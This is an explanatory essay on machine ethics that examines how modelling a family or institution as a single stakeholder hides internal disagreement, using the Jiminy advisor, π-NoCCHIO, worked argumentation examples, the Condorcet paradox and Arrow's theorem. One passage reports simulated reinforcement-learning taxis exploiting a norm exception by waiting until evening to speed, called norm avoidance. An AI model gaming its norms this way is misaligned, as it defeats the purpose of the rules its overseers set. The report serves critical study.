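# Modelling a Group as One Agent in Machine Ethics: Internal Disagreement in Families and Institutions

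## Groups as stakeholders in machine ethics

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to build machines able to weigh moral considerations when they act. The field was still small when Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, searched for papers describing a system in enough detail to build it and found 49, covering 48 machines. Machine ethics overlaps with AI alignment research, but Baum and Slavkovik (2025) note in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that machine ethicists give a machine explicit moral reasoning, whereas alignment researchers mostly have it learn acceptable conduct from human feedback.

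A machine that reasons about right and wrong needs a source of moral premises. Regulators, manufacturers and the people who live with the machine all have some claim to supply them. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) call these parties stakeholders and propose drawing on all of them at once. Freeman introduced the term in management theory in 1984, as Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) recount in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*. The wide definition covers anyone who can affect an organisation's pursuit of its purpose or is affected by it. The narrow definition covers only those without whose support the organisation would not exist. In work on AI, the machine replaces the organisation in these definitions.

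Designers can build some machines without modelling each stakeholder separately. An aircraft autopilot is ethical only in the sense that its engineers made it safe, and they can reconcile everyone's demands by hand before it ships. The philosopher James Moor called such machines implicit ethical agents, in contrast to explicit ones, which use ethical knowledge to make decisions. Liao and colleagues argue that an explicit agent has to reconcile the demands while it runs, because the relevant arguments depend on the situation and nobody can write them all down in advance. Regulators also cannot place a human delegate in every house, so each stakeholder has an artificial stand-in. If the stand-ins all agree that an available action is ethical, the machine takes it. If they disagree, or if every action seems wrong, the machine has to combine their recommendations.

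A stakeholder model is a formal or learned representation of what one stakeholder wants or judges right, which a machine uses when making decisions. Many stakeholders are groups, such as families or companies. A single-agent model of a group is a stakeholder model that represents the group's members as if they were one agent.

### A smart home and its stakeholders

Liao and colleagues explain their design with an example. A family home has internal cameras and a system that checks the air for dangers such as carbon monoxide. The system detects marijuana in a teenager's room, checks the local law and finds that possession is illegal. It must choose between doing nothing, alerting only the adults so that they can handle it, and alerting the police as well. The stakeholders are the family that owns the house, the system's manufacturer and the local law.

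The story comes from an online repository that master's students at the University of Bergen built. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Cake, death, and trolleys* as a source of benchmarks for ethical machines, and they were especially interested in dilemmas that arise only when an artificial agent makes the decision. The smart home dilemma partly fits that description. A live-in nanny could face the same choice, but no manufacturer would have a say in what she did.

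The list of stakeholders includes the family but not the teenager as an individual. Suppose the family consists of two parents and the teenager who smoked. Ajmani and colleagues call people primary stakeholders when a system affects them clearly and directly. By that standard, the teenager has a stronger claim to be listed than the manufacturer.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

A designer who draws a machine's ethics from several people must decide whose values count, how to find out what those values are, and how to combine them into one view that can guide the machine. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. He criticises designers who hope to avoid ethical choices by deferring to society. He argues that society has no single view for a machine to discover, and that the outcome depends on how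 the designer makes these three decisions at the start. The designer cannot leave them to the machine either, because a process for deciding who has a say must begin with somebody having a say, as when women in the United States first got the vote because men voted to give it to them.

Baum writes about whole societies, but his questions also arise within every stakeholder that is a group. On standing, he suggests that leaving children out of the process may not matter much as long as their parents are included, because parents invest heavily in their children's success. This is plausible for school funding, but much less so when a house must decide whether to report a teenager to those same parents, who may sincerely want what is best for their child and still disagree with the child about what the house should do.

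Even one person's values are hard to measure. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while a car that learns from a questionnaire will save energy, and either behaviour could be defended as reflecting her true view. In a household, the two methods can also end up measuring different people, as when one parent fills in the questionnaire when the system is new and the sensors then record mostly the other parent's habits.

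In aggregation, a preference ranking lists the options in a person's order of preference. A utility is a number that expresses how strongly a person favours an option, so utilities show strength as well as order. A preference profile is the list of all members' rankings or utilities. Here is an invented profile for the household, with utilities from 0 to 10.

| | Do nothing | Alert the adults only | Alert the police as well |
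|---|---|---|---|
| Parent 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Parent 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Teenager | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 18 | 15 | 6 |

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the members' preferences or judgments into one collective result. Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Slavkovik define a rule for choices as a function that takes one ordering of the options from each person and returns a non-empty set of chosen options. If the house counts first choices, alerting the adults wins by two to one. If it adds up utilities, doing nothing wins by 18 to 15, because the teenager feels much more strongly than the parents do. Adding utilities is legitimate only if the teenager's 9 and a parent's 7 are on the same scale, which is a strong assumption. If the designer denies the teenager standing, alerting the adults wins under both rules, by two first choices to none and by 13 points to 9.

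All three members would rather have the house alert only the adults than bring in the police. The Pareto condition requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does, and both rules satisfy it here. This modest requirement leaves open whether the house should tell the parents anything. Theorists have proposed further conditions, but no rule can meet all the attractive ones at once.

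Liao and colleagues represent each stakeholder by a normative system rather than by rankings or utilities. The system is a set of rules stating what counts as what, what is obligatory and what is permitted. In their example, the law is a stakeholder. One of its rules makes a minor's marijuana smoking count as illegal behaviour, and another makes it obligatory to alert the police to illegal behaviour. A normative system therefore contains reasons as well as verdicts. In *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) later worked out further how a machine can argue from such a system.

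Baum and Slavkovik distinguish combining different people's preferences from combining different values, such as privacy and welfare, within one evaluation. Modelling a family as a single agent turns the first task into the second, whatever the inputs. A parent who cares about health and a teenager who cares about being left alone become one imaginary agent who cares about both and must balance them. The balance may be sensible, but unless the designer separately records who held which value, nobody can tell from the model that the teenager objected.

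### Parents, families and institutions

How much this matters depends on the group. Two parents with equal standing are the smallest case and in one respect the most awkward, because when they disagree there is no majority. In the table, Parent 1 would prefer the house to do nothing rather than alert the police, and Parent 2 would prefer the opposite. A designer can break the tie with a default or by favouring the parent who set up the system, but either way the system treats one parent's view as the view of both, without a reason the other parent has to accept.

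The members of a family with a minor child do not have equal standing, and few people would think they should, but it is hard to say how unequal they are. Suppose the house adds utilities but multiplies the teenager's by a weight between 0 and 1. Doing nothing then scores 9 plus nine times the weight, and alerting the adults scores 13 plus twice the weight. The two scores are equal at a weight of 4/7, or about 0.57, so the teenager gets the result they prefer, which is doing nothing, at a weight of 0.6 but not at 0.5. Any single-agent model of the family implies some answer to how much each member counts, even if its designer never considered the question.

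Unlike families, institutions such as legislatures and companies have their own decision procedures. A legislature has already combined its members' views by the time a machine comes to represent the law, and the statute's wording is the same whether it passed narrowly or unanimously. The losing side usually accepts the result as the decision of the whole body. A single-agent model of an institution can therefore copy a definite decision. Liao and colleagues observe that laws already exist in written form, while manufacturers and users would have to write their norms down specially. The model loses this advantage when the institution has not decided the question, for instance if a manufacturer's legal department and its privacy team would handle the marijuana case differently and the board has never considered it.

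### Disagreement, mistaken facts and change

The simplest problem is disagreement at one moment, when members of a group know the same things but want different actions. This can cause harm even before the stakeholders' views are combined. The machine of Liao and colleagues acts on an option that all stakeholders find ethical. If local law does not call for involving the police, and the family's stand-in expresses the parents' views, then the family, manufacturer and law might all accept alerting the adults. The house would do so without weighing the teenager's objection. If the teenager were a separate stakeholder, the stakeholders would not all agree, and the house would have to deliberate.

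Members may disagree about facts as well as values. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about which moral principles should govern a decision, and families often mix the two. One parent may believe that the teenager smokes to relieve pain, and the other that it is for fun. If both think that medical use is nobody else's business, they share the relevant value and differ over a fact that a conversation or a doctor could settle. If the model of the parents records only that one favours silence and the other does not, their factual dispute will look like a moral one, and the house may seek a compromise when it needs to find out why the teenager smokes.

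Liao and colleagues also assume that each stakeholder can name its values when the system goes into service and that these values will stay fixed for the system's lifetime. This is a bold assumption for a smart home. A 15-year-old becomes an adult three years after installation, and rules about minors then no longer apply to them. Parents separate, or regret a strict rule after using it once. The group can change because its members change their minds or because its membership changes, and a single model of "the family" does not show which happened.

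### Why designers use one model for a group

Designers still have good reasons to model a group as one agent. Baum notes that aggregation is irrelevant when a group's members are found to agree. One model then works as well as a separate model of each member. Many families presumably agree on most of the decisions an automated house has to make.

The most obvious reason to model a group as one agent is that it takes less work than modelling each member. Liao and colleagues expect users to write a document setting out the norms they want the machine to apply, and they admit that the form of this document is an open problem. Getting even one such document from a household is ambitious, and getting a separate one from each member would be harder. The work grows quickly with the size of the group, and Ajmani and colleagues note that moving from individual needs to large stakeholder groups complicates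 efforts to involve them.

Tractability, meaning whether the machine and its testers can cope with the computation, also favours treating the family as one stakeholder. Three stakeholders form three pairs whose norms may clash, but if the designer splits the family into its three members, there are five stakeholders and ten pairs. With three options, each stakeholder has six possible strict rankings, so a tester checking every profile has 216 to go through for three stakeholders and 7,776 for five. Splitting would also give the family three-fifths of the weight under any rule that counts stakeholders equally. Baum uses electoral districts to show how much the grouping of individuals can alter a result. He also gives the case for grouping, with the example that each American state has two senators whatever its population, an arrangement meant to protect small states. A designer might keep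 the family as one stakeholder for a similar reason, so that the balance between family, manufacturer and law does not depend on how many children the family has.

Individuals are not consistent either. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the measured rates ran from minus 6 per cent to infinity, partly because the researchers measured in different ways. If a model of one person already resolves conflicts, then in engineering terms a model of three people only does more of the same. But an error in a car's model of the fast-driving environmentalist favours one of her own wishes over another, whereas a family model that follows the parents' rule favours their wishes over the teenager's.

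Privacy is a reason to model the family as one agent, since a joint statement of house rules reveals only what the family chose to include. To represent the members separately, the house must find out and store what each of them thinks about drugs, discipline and the police. The machine that Liao and colleagues describe also explains its decisions by citing the arguments for and against, so an explanation given to one parent could disclose what the other parent or the child had said in confidence.

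Finally, a group may want to present a single position. Parents often agree to back each other in front of the children whatever they think privately, and a company would object if a machine weighed its engineers' opinions against its board's policy. Respecting the group then seems to require accepting its joint statement as the group's view. This is convincing for the company as long as the board had the authority to set the policy. For the household, it depends on who took part in the agreement, and the teenager had no part in the one between the parents.

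## How one set of norms represents a family: the Jiminy advisor

To give a machine one joint statement, a family has to combine several people's rules in a single document. In the designs of Liao and colleagues, that document becomes one normative system, and a component called a Jiminy advisor, after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience, builds arguments from it. The machine sends the advisor its available actions and sensor readings. The advisor derives the obligations that the stakeholders' norms support and returns them as a recommendation. The 2019 version deals with the case of the smart home and the marijuana. The 2023 version adds full definitions and uses a different method to settle conflicts.

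### The family's norms in the smart home

In 2019 Liao and colleagues gave the family's normative system four entries. Three come from the parents: a child's marijuana smoking counts as bad behaviour, the house should alert the parents to bad behaviour, and once it has alerted them it should not alert the police. The fourth is the child's claim that nobody can infer illegal behaviour from smoking for a medical purpose. Liao and colleagues note whether the parents or the child supplied each entry, but they assign all four to the family.

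The child's claim attacks the legal rule that a minor's marijuana smoking counts as illegal behaviour, not the parents' norms, so the child is on the parents' side against calling the police. The system gives the child no way to object to the house telling the parents. The example therefore includes disagreement between the family and the law but none within the family.

An argument links facts and norms to a conclusion. One argument attacks another if it contradicts one of the other's steps or implies that the step does not follow. The parents' norms yield an argument against alerting the police. So do the manufacturer's, because a company that wants to do good for its consumers should not report them unless the law requires it. The law's norms yield an argument for alerting the police. The child's claim attacks the law's argument. However, the house has observed signs that the smoking was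 recreational, and an argument from this observation attacks the child's claim.

The advisor then looks for extensions. An extension is a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that defend each other by attacking any outside argument that attacks one of them. Nothing attacks the argument from observation, so the child's claim is excluded. Two largest extensions remain. One contains the law's argument, so the house should alert the police, and the other contains the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments, so it should not.

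To choose between the two extensions, the paper attaches values to the norms and assumes a ranking: legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and, last, health. The extension that favours the police carries legality and health, while the other carries every value except legality. Under the democratic principle, a first set of values is at least as good as a second if every value in the second is matched or outranked by some value in the first. Legality outranks everything else, so the house alerts the police. Under the elitist principle, the first set is at least as good as the second if the second contains some value that is matched or outranked by every value in the first. Both sets contain health, which ranks last, so they tie, and the principle doesn't settle whether the house should alert the police.

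When all the values are ranked in a single line, as they are here, the democratic principle compares the highest value on each side, and the elitist principle compares the lowest. Neither involves voting, so legality alone outweighs the five values on the other side, and ten more family norms about autonomy would not change the result.

The result then depends largely on who supplies the ranking. The authors expect certification authorities to publish rankings, but suggest that users could set their own for non-critical systems. Suppose one parent puts legality first, and the other moves responsibility above it. The house calls the police under the first parent's ranking but not under the second's, if it follows the democratic principle. A house with only one ranking cannot represent the parents' disagreement.

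### Norms and defeats in the 2023 version

By 2023 Liao and colleagues had dropped the ranking of values and sorted the rules in a normative system into constitutive norms (what counts as what), regulative norms (obligations), and permissive norms (exceptions). All stakeholders share one list of observed facts and one vocabulary, including a list of which statements conflict.

To build an argument, the advisor starts from the facts, applies as many constitutive norms as it needs, and finishes with at most one regulative or permissive norm. An obligation cannot trigger a further obligation, so the parents' argument from 2019 would fail under the new definitions. It moves from "the house should alert the parents" to "the house should not alert the police", but the second norm now applies only once the house has actually alerted the parents.

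Facts take priority over classifications, classifications over obligations, and permissions over obligations. An attack counts as a defeat unless the attacking argument has lower priority than the step it attacks. Two contradictory obligations have equal priority, so they defeat each other and the advisor gets more than one extension. In the Jiminy framework, a moral dilemma is a clash between obligations in different extensions. A normative conflict is a clash between classifications, as when one stakeholder thinks that a remark counts as blasphemy and another does not. The advisor mainly looks for moral dilemmas and deals with normative conflicts only when they bear on a dilemma.

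The definitions allow a stakeholder to "be in conflict about its own norms", and the main example contains such a case. A smart speaker in a home has picked up information about a grave danger to society. Its human user has supplied one norm that devices collecting user data should protect privacy, and another that devices learning of such a danger should report it to the authorities. Both norms apply, so the user's norms split into two incompatible sets, one requiring privacy and the other a report.

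This split disappears before the advisor consults anyone else. The list of conflicts lets the duty to protect privacy attack the duty to report, but not the reverse, so privacy prevails and the user is left with one extension. For a single person, this may be a fair record of which duty comes first. If the "user" were a couple, one attached to privacy and the other to reporting, their disagreement would be settled in favour of privacy because of a technical entry in that list.

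### Four levels of agreement

The manufacturer and the law are the other stakeholders in the smart speaker case. The manufacturer wants the speaker to collect data without permission when it detects a danger. The law requires the manufacturer's device to be lawful and companies doing business in Norway to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The advisor can look for an agreement at four levels.

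| Level | What the advisor works with | Obligations it finds for the smart speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder's arguments separately | Law: comply with the law. Manufacturer: collect data without permission. User: protect privacy |
| 2 | All the stakeholders' arguments together | Either collect data without permission and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| 3 | All the norms merged, with any new arguments this allows | Either comply with the law, report and comply with the GDPR; or collect data without permission and report; or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
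| 4 | The merged norms, with some stakeholders ranked above others | Comply with the law, report and comply with the GDPR |

If the advisor finds no dilemma at a level, it can stop there and recommend every obligation that appears in at least one extension. At level one, every pair of stakeholders is in conflict. At level two, the manufacturer's argument for collecting data defeats the user's argument for privacy. This reinstates the user's argument for reporting, which had been defeated within the user's own system.

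Level three merges the stakeholders' norms, which allows arguments that no stakeholder could build alone. The manufacturer has a norm that being registered in Norway counts as doing business there, and the law has a norm that such businesses must comply with the GDPR. Together, these norms create an obligation to comply with the GDPR. Merging the norms makes this case worse by raising the number of extensions from two to three. In a variant where the law permits the device not to protect privacy, merging them removes every dilemma.

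At level four, the advisor applies selection norms, which rank one stakeholder above another in given circumstances. Here the law outranks the manufacturer if the device collects data, and outranks the user if there is a grave danger. If there is no such danger, the user outranks the law.

The speaker ends up reporting the danger, overriding the user's privacy. If the user is a couple, this outcome favors the partner whose norm lost at level one. The model does not record this reversal because both norms carry the same label.

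### Two parents in one normative system

A constructed example, with different parents from those in the earlier table, shows what can go wrong when the members' norms interact. Parent A holds that a child's marijuana smoking is bad behaviour, and that the house should tell only the adults in the house about bad behaviour. Parent B holds that smoking is not bad behaviour, but that the house should tell the school about bad behaviour, such as bullying. The house cannot both tell only the adults and tell the school. In the example, it detects that the child has smoked marijuana.

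Suppose the designer files all these norms under "family". The advisor can then build one argument that the smoking was bad behaviour and another that it was not, and these defeat each other. From the first argument it can conclude that the house should tell only the adults, or that it should tell the school, and these conclusions also defeat each other. This gives three largest extensions.

| Classification | Obligation | Who accepts the whole extension |
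|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour | Tell only the adults | Parent A |
| Not bad behaviour | None | Parent B |
| Bad behaviour | Tell the school | Nobody |

The last extension combines Parent A's classification with Parent B's rule. Parent A wants the matter kept among the adults, and Parent B thinks there is nothing to tell the school. Yet at level one, before any other stakeholder is involved, the advisor treats telling the school as one of the family's own positions.

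Suppose the manufacturer and the law have no norms on the subject. The two obligations clash, so the advisor moves up through the levels. Levels two and three add nothing because the parents' norms are already in one system, and level four cannot resolve the clash either, for reasons given below. Liao and colleagues mention two options for a dilemma that remains after all four levels. The advisor can leave the machine free to choose, or it can pass on the obligations from a largest group of extensions that do not clash. In this family, one such group requires telling only the adults and the other requires telling the school. They give no general rule for choosing between such groups, so an arbitrary tie-break could lead the house to inform the school against the wishes of both parents.

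The result is different if each parent has a separate model. Parent A's norms yield the obligation to tell only the adults. Parent B's norms yield the classification "not bad behaviour" but no obligation, because the rule about the school never applies. The parents still disagree about the classification, but their obligations do not conflict, so the advisor stops at level one and recommends telling only the adults. The argument for telling the school needs one norm from each parent, so the advisor cannot build it before level three.

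This keeps the school out of it, but it is hardly fair to Parent B, who thinks the house has nothing to report to anyone. The advisor overrides that view without considering it, because a parent who derives no obligation cannot conflict with one who does. Even a norm permitting the house to leave the adults uninformed would make no difference at level one, where the advisor compares only obligations. For the advisor to consider the view, Parent B would have to express it as an obligation, for instance that the house must keep the matter private.

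Separate models may also only delay the argument for telling the school, not prevent it. If the law requires the house to alert the police, that requirement conflicts with Parent A's norm at level one, and pooling the arguments at level two does not resolve the conflict. The advisor then merges everyone's norms at level three, which produces the argument for telling the school.

The grounded extension, a more cautious way of accepting arguments, avoids the mistake. It contains only arguments that nothing attacks and those they defend, directly or through a chain of defences. But for the merged family, it contains only the fact that the child smoked, so the house gets no recommendation from the family. With separate models, the grounded extensions still lead the house to tell only the adults.

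A family sometimes needs to combine its members' norms. One parent may know that a certain rash counts as an allergic reaction, and the other that an allergic reaction calls for a particular medicine. Their combined argument is better than either parent's alone, as with the argument for complying with the GDPR. In both cases, nobody who contributes a norm rejects a step in the argument. But Parent B rejects the classification that triggers Parent B's own rule. A designer could discard any combined argument if one of its contributors accepts the opposite of one of its steps. This test requires knowing who supplied each norm, and the label "family" removes that information.

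### Ranking the parents and explaining the result

A selection norm has to rank one stakeholder above another, so if the parents are a single stakeholder, a designer cannot write the norm "on health matters, Parent A outranks Parent B". The advisor can rank the whole family above the manufacturer or below the law, but two arguments that both come from the family remain equal. An outside norm can still break the tie, for instance if the law outranks the family and forbids one of the two actions.

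Giving the parents separate labels makes the ranking possible, but the 2023 definition then has an odd effect on mixed arguments. When the advisor compares two arguments, it sets aside the stakeholders who contributed to both. The first argument outranks the second if it has at least one contributor left and each of these outranks every remaining contributor to the second. Both parents contribute to the argument for telling the school, but only Parent A contributes to the argument for telling only the adults. Setting Parent A aside leaves Parent B with nobody to outrank, so the condition holds automatically and telling the school ranks higher.

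Now suppose the family adopts a selection norm that puts Parent A above Parent B. Parent A's view that smoking is bad behaviour prevails. The mixed argument then defeats Parent A's own, and the house tells the school, even though Parent A explicitly ruled that out. This result is probably unintended, though the paper's smart speaker example uses the same clause. There, the argument for complying with the GDPR outranks the manufacturer's own argument, even though it relies on one of the manufacturer's norms. That ranking looks right because the law also outranks the manufacturer.

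Ranking the parents before merging their norms avoids the problem. Liao and colleagues note that a designer can apply selection norms to the separate or pooled arguments instead, though they don't give the details. In the example, putting Parent A first would lead the house to tell only the adults, and putting Parent B first would leave it with no obligation. The family would still have to decide who may write a selection norm.

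Using one set of norms for the whole family also makes the advisor's explanations less informative. The 2023 advisor explains a recommendation by tracing the argument for it back to its facts and norms, then showing why each attack on the argument fails. If the house tells the school, the explanation will be that the child smoked, that the family regards smoking as bad behaviour, and that the family wants the school to know about bad behaviour. Each parent holds only one of these two views. Parent A cannot tell from the explanation whether Parent B secretly asked for the school to be told or the software combined their norms.

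If each parent has a label, the explanation can show whose norm supplied each step. The advisor can also present the recommendations from rival extensions and explain why one was chosen. This would be much more useful to two parents trying to work out why the school has called, but it would also give them less privacy.

### A model for each member

The advisor might avoid these failures if each family member had a normative system and the advisor ran its levels within the family first. Liao and colleagues do not propose this for the members of one stakeholder. In 2019 they listed "recursive modeling of stakeholders by other stakeholders" as future work, but this seems to mean that one stakeholder's model would contain a model of another.

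For a family, the advisor would first work out each member's extensions and check whether their obligations clash. If they do, it would pool the members' arguments, so that one parent's objection could defeat another's reasoning without attributing any new reasoning to them. If the family has agreed on selection norms, the advisor could then apply them. It would merge the members' norms only after these steps, and would discard any argument that combines several members' norms if one of those members rejects it.

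Some disagreements will remain after these steps. The family model should then pass on a set of extensions, with the names of the members who support each, without choosing between them. The existing definitions can already handle this at level one of the wider process, since they allow a stakeholder to have several extensions. Level two works with arguments, so the family would have to pass on the arguments in those extensions too. The advisor would also need to repeat the test for mixed arguments at the outer level three, or the argument for telling the school would return when all the stakeholders' norms are combined.

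A second constructed case shows why the family should pass on a set of positions instead of a single verdict. Suppose both parents agree that smoking is bad behaviour, but still disagree about whether the house should tell only the adults or the school. The law forbids the house to send information about a minor to a school, and a selection norm ranks the law above every member of the family. If the family passes on both positions, the law's prohibition defeats the argument for telling the school. The house then tells only the adults, which satisfies Parent A and complies with the law.

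If the family model had already broken the tie in favour of telling the school, that would have been the only family position to reach the wider process. The law would have defeated it, and the house would have told nobody, although both parents wanted it to tell someone. Breaking the tie early would have removed the only option that could satisfy both a parent and the law.

Nesting also lets the family remain one stakeholder. A selection norm such as "the law outranks the family" can apply to every member at once, so the designer doesn't have to rewrite the outer rules when a child is born. Members still have separate labels within the family.

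### The cost of separate models

Each higher level adds arguments or defeats, and Liao and colleagues warn that the number of candidate extensions grows exponentially. Four arguments have 16 possible subsets, and twenty have more than a million. Disagreements also increase the number of extensions. If two parents take opposite sides on ten unrelated questions that arise at once, there are 1,024 ways of siding with one parent or the other on each question. Each way is an extension, and a family model that passes on all of them is of little use.

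Modelling family members separately does not always add arguments, however. Apart from the observed fact, the merged model of the two parents starts with four arguments, while the separate models together have only three until level three. The growth comes mostly from recording disagreements that a joint document would have left out, and from running the levels twice. Few of a household's disagreements are likely to arise at once. When the house detects smoke, the advisor needs only the norms that apply to smoke, and the 2023 definitions let a designer restrict the advisor to particular decisions.

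For urgent decisions, the authors suggest that the advisor start at level one and keep improving its recommendation until time runs out. This is sensible for a car, but in a family the result may depend on the processor's speed. If Parents A and B have separate labels, a house with a slow processor tells only the adults, while one fast enough to reach level three finds an argument for telling the school.

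Separate models also require more from the family members, who must all use the same vocabulary and the same list of conflicts. If Parent A thinks that telling a grandmother is compatible with telling only the adults in the house, and Parent B does not, they must settle this before the advisor can compare their norms. The order in which people write their norms may matter too. In 2019 Liao and colleagues pointed out that a user who writes norms after seeing the manufacturer's and the law's might gain an unfair advantage. A parent who fills in the form after seeing the other parent's answers might gain the same advantage.

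### A learning machine with stakeholder avatars

In the doctoral dissertation *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) attaches a modified Jiminy to a machine that uses reinforcement learning. Van der Torre, one of Jiminy's designers, supervised the work. In reinforcement learning, a machine tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward. Alcaraz's architecture, π-NoCCHIO, adds a second signal for norm violations. The machine learns to predict both rewards and violations, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward among those with the fewest expected violations.

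Each stakeholder still has one model, which Alcaraz calls an avatar. In the dissertation's description of the original Jiminy, the family is again one stakeholder, alongside the manufacturer and the law. The main example of the new architecture is an autonomous taxi whose two stakeholders, a taxi company and law enforcement, are both organisations. The definitions would also allow a separate avatar for each parent, so the designer chooses whether to group them.

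The avatars do less than Jiminy's stakeholder models, because the regulative norms come with the machine's environment and the avatars argue only about whether each norm applies in a given situation. For example, one norm forbids the taxi to stop on the road. The company's avatar offers an exception for taxis, and law enforcement's avatar offers an argument that defeats the exception when there is a parking spot nearby. The advisor pools these arguments and, in the recommended version, computes the grounded extension. If the norm still applies and the taxi has broken it, the taxi receives a penalty of one.

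When a family has a single avatar, this procedure can reject a whole norm because the parents disagree about one exception. Suppose a norm forbids the house to tell the school what happens at home. Parent A wants an exception for drugs, Parent B wants none, and their arguments attack each other. Neither argument enters the grounded extension, so the status of the norm is undecided. The advisor can break such ties with a fixed ranking of avatars, but the ranking does not help here because both arguments belong to the same avatar. The advisor then treats the norm as rejected and records no violation if the house tells the school about anything that happens at home.

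If the parents had separate avatars, the ranking could decide between them. The norm would apply if Parent B ranked higher, and the exception would apply if Parent A did. But unlike Jiminy's selection norms, the ranking does not vary with circumstances, so the same parent would win every tie.

A learning machine may also exploit gaps in its norms. Alcaraz trained simulated taxis for two million steps on a ten-by-ten grid. They learned to avoid violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without violations. In a variant where the taxi lost nothing by waiting before it picked up a passenger, it waited until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. If disagreement between parents switches a norm off, a house that learns in the same way could come to favour situations where the parents disagree.

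The architecture eases some of the difficulties of modelling members separately. An ordinary laptop processor took about 6 milliseconds on average to compute the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks, so a few extra family members should not slow the advisor down much. The trade-off is the same as before, since grounded extensions are quick to compute partly because they leave disputed questions open.

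The other benefit is privacy. Alcaraz objects that Jiminy makes stakeholders disclose everything they know, which others can then use against them, and that they may respond by disclosing very little. A teenager asked to write down norms about drugs would have good reason to hold back. In π-NoCCHIO, the designer can remove the avatars after training and reconnect them only to investigate an incident. The house would then hold no readable record of each member's views, but it also could not explain its decisions by citing those views until someone reconnected the avatars.

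Alcaraz also proposes an algorithm called ARIA, which learns the exceptions to a known norm from records of behaviour and presents them as a graph of arguments. This would spare families most of the writing that Jiminy requires, but it would not by itself distinguish between family members. If a household's records show that the school heard about bad behaviour only sometimes, the algorithm will look for circumstances that explain the difference, such as the time of day or the kind of offence. The explanation may be which parent was at home, but the algorithm can find this only if the records include it.

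## Why members' views may not add up to one coherent agent

Some groups have no single view for any method to find, and this can happen with only two parents. The designer of the merged family model that told the school could look for a better way to merge the parents' views, but might not find one for this reason.

Suppose a home assistant switches off a teenager's phone at night, and the options are a limit of 9 pm, 10 pm or 11 pm, or no limit. One parent, Ruth, ranks them in that order, from best to worst. The other, Daniel, prefers 11 pm, then 10 pm, then no limit, and puts 9 pm last. With two voters, a majority requires both of them, so majority voting gives the same answers as the Pareto condition. Ruth and Daniel agree that 10 pm and 11 pm are each better than no limit, but they disagree about the other four pairs, so the assistant can't use either rule to choose among the three limits.

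Treating each disagreement as a tie does not help, because the assistant would have to score 9 pm the same as both 10 pm and no limit while scoring 10 pm above no limit, which is impossible. A tie would also misdescribe the parents, since neither is indifferent.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

When three members choose between two options and nobody is indifferent, one option always gets a majority. Three adult children share a monitoring system for their mother, who has dementia and sometimes leaves the house at night. The system can alert a neighbour (X), a cousin who lives an hour away (Y) or the police (Z).

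| | Ranking | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| First child | X, Y, Z | Someone familiar should meet her |
| Second child | Y, Z, X | The neighbours should not know |
| Third child | Z, X, Y | Someone should find her quickly |

The first and third children prefer the neighbour to the cousin. The first and second prefer the cousin to the police. The second and third prefer the police to the neighbour. Each child has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who described it.

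A machine that assumes the family has one ranking will still produce an answer. Suppose it compares two options, then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with the neighbour and the cousin, it calls the police. If it starts with the cousin and the police, it calls the neighbour. The option left out of the first comparison always wins, so the programmer who set the order of comparisons has chosen whom to alert. Whichever option the machine picks, two of the three children would have preferred the same alternative.

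A machine that learns a score for each option fails less visibly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual way of fitting scores to people's choices ranks each option, in the ideal case, by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn rival. Here two-thirds of the children prefer each option to one rival and one-third prefer it to the other, so all three options average one-half. The model scores them equally, as it would if none of the children cared whom the system called. In practice, an accident such as one child answering more questions would then determine the result.

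Cycles may be rare. Of the 216 possible profiles for three people and three options, 12 produce a cycle, or about 5.6 per cent if every profile is equally likely. In practice some profiles are more likely than others, because people's views often follow a common pattern. When choosing a phone limit, for instance, most people have a favourite time and like the others less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed that when voters have such preferences, called single-peaked, majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no arrangement of the options makes Condorcet's rankings single-peaked. Each option is somebody's last choice, which can't happen to the middle option when preferences are single-peaked. A family is therefore more likely to produce a cycle when deciding whom to alert,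 where each option has a different kind of drawback, than when deciding bedtimes.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that replacing majority voting with another procedure would not solve the problem in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his requirements for a procedure that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

- **Social Ordering:** the result always ranks the options, possibly with ties, and never contains a cycle.
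- **Unrestricted Domain:** the procedure works for any rankings the members may have.
- **Weak Pareto:** the group shares every unanimous preference, as the Pareto condition demands.
- **Non-Dictatorship:** no one member's strict preferences always become the group's.
- **Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives:** how the group compares two options depends only on how the members compare those two.

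Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five if there are at least two people and at least three options.

Ruth and Daniel's case shows how the requirements conflict. Ruth prefers 9 pm to 10 pm, and Daniel prefers the opposite. Suppose the assistant sides with Ruth or declares a tie. Daniel then decides that 10 pm is better than 11 pm, so his ranking becomes 10 pm, 11 pm, no limit, 9 pm. Neither parent has changed their preference between 9 pm and 10 pm, so Independence requires the assistant to keep ranking 9 pm at least as high as 10 pm. Both parents now prefer 10 pm to 11 pm, so Weak Pareto requires it to rank 10 pm above 11 pm. For its ranking to be an ordering, it must then put 9 pm above 11 pm, although Daniel prefers 11 pm to 9 pm.

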